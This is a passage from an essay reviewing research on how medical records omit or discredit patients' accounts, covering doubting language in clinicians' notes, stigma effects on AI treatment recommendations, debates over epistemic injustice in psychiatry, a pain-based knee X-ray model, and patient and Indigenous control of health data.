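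Elliot Mishler, an American social psychologist, applied the idea to medical interviews in *The Discourse of Medicine* (1984). He analysed recordings line by line and distinguished the "voice of medicine", used to ask where it hurts and for how long, from the "voice of the lifeworld", in which patients connect symptoms to the rest of their lives. In one recording, a doctor asks a woman how long she has been drinking heavily, and she says since she got married. The doctor then asks how long that is. Doctors need the number, but a record with only the number omits a possible reason for her drinking.

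Mishler's method shows how such details disappear, but not how often. In *Algorithmic emergence?*, Emah and Bennett (2025) expect AI to make the loss worse. They argue that evidence-based medicine already favours measurable data over the knowledge of patients and staff, and that AI concentrates on the parts of medicine that computers can handle.

Patients do not always want their care to focus more on their everyday lives. Grim (2023) draws on interviews with users and staff of psychiatric services. Patients said that important parts of their lives went unmentioned because appointments were short and the forms inflexible. But some valued medical explanations, and some lost years because family doctors had concentrated so much on social causes that they failed to refer them to specialists.

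### Housing, work and identity in the record

American doctors can record problems with housing, work or money using diagnosis codes called Z codes, but they rarely do. Only about 1.6% of people in traditional Medicare had such a code in their 2019 claims, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the programme. Since October 2023 the agency has paid hospitals more for treating some homeless patients, which gives them a reason to record homelessness but not other problems, such as a job that leaves no time for appointments.

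People who see doctors less also have less in their medical records. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) analysed 13 million notes about 1.5 million patients in one American health system, an average of roughly eight or nine notes per patient.

| Insurance | Patients | Notes per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare | 294,324 | 14.5 |
| Medicaid | 228,891 | 8.2 |
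| Commercial | 901,868 | 7.0 |
| None | 110,462 | 4.7 |

Medicare patients have the most notes, as expected for a group mostly over 65. Uninsured patients may be younger or healthier than the others, which could partly explain why they have so few. But a model still has less information about them, and a record that lists few illnesses can make a sick patient look healthy.

The same records list 182 patients as nonbinary, about 0.01%. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, about 1% of American adults described themselves that way. At that rate, about 15,000 of these patients would be nonbinary. Some may have preferred not to tell the hospital, and others may never have been asked. The review *Sexual orientation and gender identity data collection in healthcare* (2026) describes the collection of this information as inconsistent.

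Missing fields limit what researchers can study. Beach and colleagues could adjust their results for insurance, their closest proxy for income, but not for disability, housing or work. Few hospitals have a reason to record migration status, although Florida and Texas now require many hospitals to ask patients about it.

Researchers also remove people whose records are unclear or whose group is small. Andrews, Shah and Cheng (2023), in *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records*, used intensive care notes from Boston. They dropped everyone listed as multiracial or of unknown race, along with 38 Middle Eastern and 9 Caribbean patients. With some other exclusions, this cut the sample from 46,146 to 32,864. Nine people are too few for a useful average, but dropping them prevents their data from being pooled with data from other studies.

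### Doubt in doctors' notes

Beach and colleagues looked mainly for words that cast doubt on patients. Some question a patient's sincerity, such as "claims" or "insists". Others question competence, such as "poor historian", medical shorthand for someone who cannot give a reliable account. Reviewers labelled thousands of excerpts by hand, and the researchers used them to train a model to distinguish phrases that express disbelief, such as "he insists he has stopped drinking", from those that don't, such as "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist". The model was right 92% of the time.

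Such words appeared in about 7 of every 1,000 notes about white patients and 11 of every 1,000 about Black patients. The table gives the odds compared with notes about white patients, adjusted for age, sex, insurance, use of an interpreter, addiction, severe mental illness, department and type of clinician.

| Notes about | Doubt about sincerity | Doubt about competence | Praise as a good historian |
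|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 1.16 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Hispanic patients | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Asian patients | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

The largest gap is also the hardest to interpret. A patient with dementia or delirium may in fact be unable to give a history, and the researchers did not adjust for either condition. If these conditions were more common among the Black patients, part of the 1.50 would reflect accurate description. But adjusting for addiction may hide some bias, if doctors are too quick to give Black patients that diagnosis. Terms such as "drug-seeking" were less common in notes about Black patients than in other notes, which goes against the pattern.

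*Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, a study of 54,936 hospital admission notes, counted conventional terms such as "denies" and "complains" as expressions of doubt and found such language in most notes. Doctors have used these terms for nearly 200 years and may not intend to express doubt. Even so, notes about Black patients were more likely to contain such language than notes about white patients.

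There is less evidence on sex. Andrews and colleagues cite earlier work in which both Black patients and women were more likely to have such language in their records. When they analyzed race and sex together, they found differences that did not appear when they analyzed either alone. But they counted every match with their word lists, which include "says", and they describe their cutoff for calling a patient wronged as arbitrary. The study supports reporting results for Black women separately, but it is not a reliable measure of the size of any gap.

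### What the notes teach a model

Sickle cell disease is an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain. In an experiment that Andrews and colleagues cite, clinicians who read a stigmatising note about a patient with the disease thought worse of the patient and chose weaker pain treatment. Such notes affect language models in a similar way.

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral cases about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They added up to 21 phrases expressing doubt, blame or contempt to each case, leaving vital signs and test results unchanged. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment plans for each case, and the researchers scored the plans 0, 50 or 100, giving higher scores to fuller treatment.

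All nine models tended to recommend less treatment after reading the stigmatising versions. A single phrase was enough to shift the results, and expressions of doubt lowered treatment scores most. Fibromyalgia was the most affected condition, perhaps because no test can confirm it and so offset the doubt. The phrases had a far larger effect than the patient's name, age, race or gender. A model could therefore pass a swap test and still recommend less treatment for Black patients if doctors write about them with more doubt.

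Some of the paired phrases differ in more than tone. One patient "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" in the stigmatising version but "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" in the neutral one. A careful doctor might treat those two patients differently. The scoring also assumes that more treatment is better, which is doubtful for, say, an MRI scan of an arthritic knee. These flaws make the size of the effect uncertain, but they do little to explain why doubt about a patient's pain lowers the scores.

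Asking the models to reason for longer reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having them rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding helped less. Removing loaded words may also remove information, and *Echoes of Biases* (2023) proposed testing whether a model that predicts deaths in intensive care becomes less accurate when those words are taken out. *Write It Like You See It* (2022), as Andrews and colleagues summarise it, found that after race was deleted from the notes, models could still detect a patient's race when humans could not, and still gave biased treatment recommendations.

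Akinlade (2026) argues in *Scaling injustice* that doctors should write records differently in the first place. The paper is about dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct identities and gaps in memory. Many psychiatrists doubt the diagnosis, and patients wait an average of 6 to 12 years for it. Records typically have a fixed field for identity, so a patient's account is scattered over separate entries and looks incoherent to the next reader.

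Some of Akinlade's suggested wording is clearly better, such as "reports" instead of "claims". But one rewrite of a note about binge eating adds memory loss, which the original does not mention, and suggests a dissociative cause. This replaces one doctor's interpretation with another's, and a model would learn the new one just as readily.

### What patients say about being doubted

Medical notes contain only the parts of patients' accounts that patients decided to share. In Grim's studies, some patients stayed silent because staff had not believed them before, and others softened what they said to avoid seeming difficult. Staff often took the silence to mean that the patient did not want to take part in decisions. Someone who later reads the record, or trains a model on it, cannot tell whether a patient had nothing to add or had given up on speaking.

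In The Polyphony, the philosopher Leo Gunn describes falling ill at 16 and seeing doctors who suspected exaggeration or mental illness because the test results were more or less normal. Gunn began to wonder whether the pain was real. Participants in research by the British group Chronic Illness Inclusion described similar self-doubt. Gunn reports that many patients avoid doctors after such experiences, so disbelief can lead to sparse medical records. Patients have also invented terms that doctors lacked, such as "brain fog", and a record with no place for these terms leaves out the clearest description available.

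Researchers often exclude people with dementia when communication or informed consent is difficult. Calabrese, Brigiano and colleagues (2026), in *I'm still here and my opinion matters*, found only ten studies of epistemic injustice against people with dementia, most of them theoretical.

Views of medical AI are mixed. Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, questioned 20 people in Britain, 17 of them from marginalised groups and seven with a disability or health condition. To prompt discussion, they described a system that asks emergency patients a list of questions on a tablet and suggests tests to a doctor. The participants were cautiously optimistic, but all had worries, including bias, loss of human contact and exclusion of people who have trouble with the technology or the language. They mostly wanted regulators to deal with these. The researchers picked participants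 for variety, so their answers don't establish how common any view is. The researchers also drew their themes partly from existing theory, so "epistemic injustice" may be their name for a worry that participants put differently.

### Asserted or shown?

Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, think the claim that psychiatrists unfairly disbelieve people because of a psychiatric diagnosis rests on a handful of anecdotes. They accept that racial and gender bias exists throughout medicine, but argue that a psychiatric diagnosis, unlike race, can bear on how reliable someone is. If a depressed patient denies a recent suicide attempt but has a nearly toxic level of paracetamol in the blood and marks around the neck, a good psychiatrist would doubt the denial and look for more information.

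They add that the worst published cases, such as that of a former nun whose doctors mistook a religious ritual for psychosis, already violate ordinary standards of care. They fear that psychiatrists who worry about seeming unjust will act as though they believe everything patients tell them.

Grim replied that the editorial covered only part of the literature. In her studies, staff tended to underestimate patients' ability to make decisions, and a temporary loss of insight could lead them to treat a patient as generally irrational. *Epistemic justice is an essential component of good psychiatric care* (Aftab, 2023) and *Epistemic Injustice Should Matter to Psychiatrists* (Kidd, Spencer and Harris, 2023) also rejected the editorial. If Aftab is right that epistemic justice is part of good care, the dispute is partly about whether the concept helps psychiatrists notice failures that their standards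 already forbid.

Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, extended the criticism to medicine as a whole. They found no empirical study of how widespread epistemic injustice is, and noticed that later papers often cite earlier ones as proof of claims those papers had only proposed. They also reread Carel and Kidd's story of the doctor who went on stitching a woman in pain. If he had one stitch left, injecting an anaesthetic might have hurt her more than finishing. In that case he believed her but explained himself badly.

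Byrne, Carel and colleagues responded in *A reply to "Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare"* (2026). They concede that there are few systematic studies but reject the idea that research should wait for large surveys. They add that a doctor with a sound medical reason for ignoring a patient may also be unconsciously prejudiced. That is true, but almost any dismissal would then fit the theory, so Hummel's demand for evidence of prejudice still stands. The reply cites surveys in which many doctors express prejudices about people with certain illnesses, and a Norwegian questionnaire in which people who reported more epistemic injustice were lonelier and more depressed, though this does not show which causes which.

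Both sides quote a doctor who ignores remarks like "when I eat lettuce my elbow hurts". In their best example, Byrne and colleagues point out that leafy vegetables contain nickel, and that a nickel allergy, which is more common in women, can cause joint pain. Doctors cannot investigate every such remark, but which ones seem irrelevant to them depends on which illnesses researchers have studied.

Beach and colleagues' study of medical notes provides some of the numbers that Nielsen and colleagues asked for, but mostly on race, where Kious and colleagues already accept that bias exists. The study did not ask patients whether they felt disbelieved or measure clinicians' prejudices, and Nielsen and colleagues want research to do both. There is still little data on how often patients are disbelieved because of a psychiatric diagnosis. *Understanding epistemic injustice among individuals with psychotic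 experiences*, a plan for a review, aims to find out what evidence exists.

### Knee pain as a label

Researchers can sometimes compare patients' accounts with physical evidence. Black Americans with knee arthritis report more pain than white Americans whose X-rays show equally severe disease. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress. Or the grades used to rate severity on X-rays, which date from the 1950s and came from studies of white British people, may miss a cause of pain inside the knee.

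In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues trained a model on knee X-rays, using each patient's own pain score as the label instead of a radiologist's grade. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the model's predictions accounted for 43%. If Black patients reported pain 10 points worse on average, the gap would be about 9 points among patients with the same grade and about 6 among patients with the same prediction. The results were similar for patients with low incomes or less education, and they depended on training data from a diverse group of patients.

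The study suggests that doctors who attributed the extra pain to stress or exaggeration were often wrong. But models can recognise race in X-rays, and this one may simply have predicted more pain for Black patients. That would account for much of the gap without detecting anything in the knee. To rule this out, researchers must check that the predictions distinguish patients in more pain from those in less pain within each racial group.

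Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, used the same collection of knee X-rays to train models to predict whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer. The models did better than chance, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.73, although knee X-rays do not show what people eat or drink. The models had probably picked up signs of the hospital, the machine or the kind of patient. This does not refute the pain study, but it shows that a model can predict correctly without a medical reason. No trial appears to have tested whether surgeons who see a pain-based score choose different patients for knee replacement, or whether those patients do better.

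### Who decides what to collect

In the knee study, the researchers chose to train the model to predict patients' pain, and the patients had no part in that choice. Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito (2025), in *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy*, argue that people should govern how others know them, including the words that researchers use for them. Two of them, both trans women, base the argument on their own experiences online and in research. Applied to hospital forms, their argument would mean letting nonbinary people help decide which genders a form lists and who can see the answer.

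The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since 2025, lets patients see their records and share them with doctors. Public bodies decide who may use the data for research, although patients can opt out. Kundu (2026), in *Who holds the power?*, notes that these bodies may have different priorities from patients, and that it is not yet clear whether enough communities have a say in what data is collected. She recommends consulting communities when researchers put datasets together.

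Indigenous peoples have gone further, partly because of cases like the Havasupai's, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon. Starting in 1990, researchers at Arizona State University took blood from members for what the tribe understood to be a study of diabetes. Researchers also used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. This offended members, and the research on origins contradicted the tribe's history. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 and return the samples. Individual consent could not have fully protected the tribe, because blood from a few members can reveal something about all of them.

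First Nations in Canada claim the right to own, control, access and possess data about their communities, and the international CARE principles of 2019 also call for Indigenous authority over such data. A nation that holds its own data can let researchers use it without handing over the records. It can also decide not to take part, though the resulting tools may then work less well for its members.

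Being visible in health data can be dangerous for other groups too. In 2023 Vanderbilt University Medical Center gave transgender patients' records to Tennessee's attorney general, who was investigating its billing. In June 2025 the Associated Press reported that American health officials had given immigration authorities personal data on people enrolled in Medicaid, including their immigration status. A hospital that records migration status or gender identity can check whether a model works poorly for those patients, but officials who obtain the records can use the same field to list them. Removing names does little to protect a small group. In a health system with only 182 nonbinary patients, an age and a clinic might be enough to identify one.
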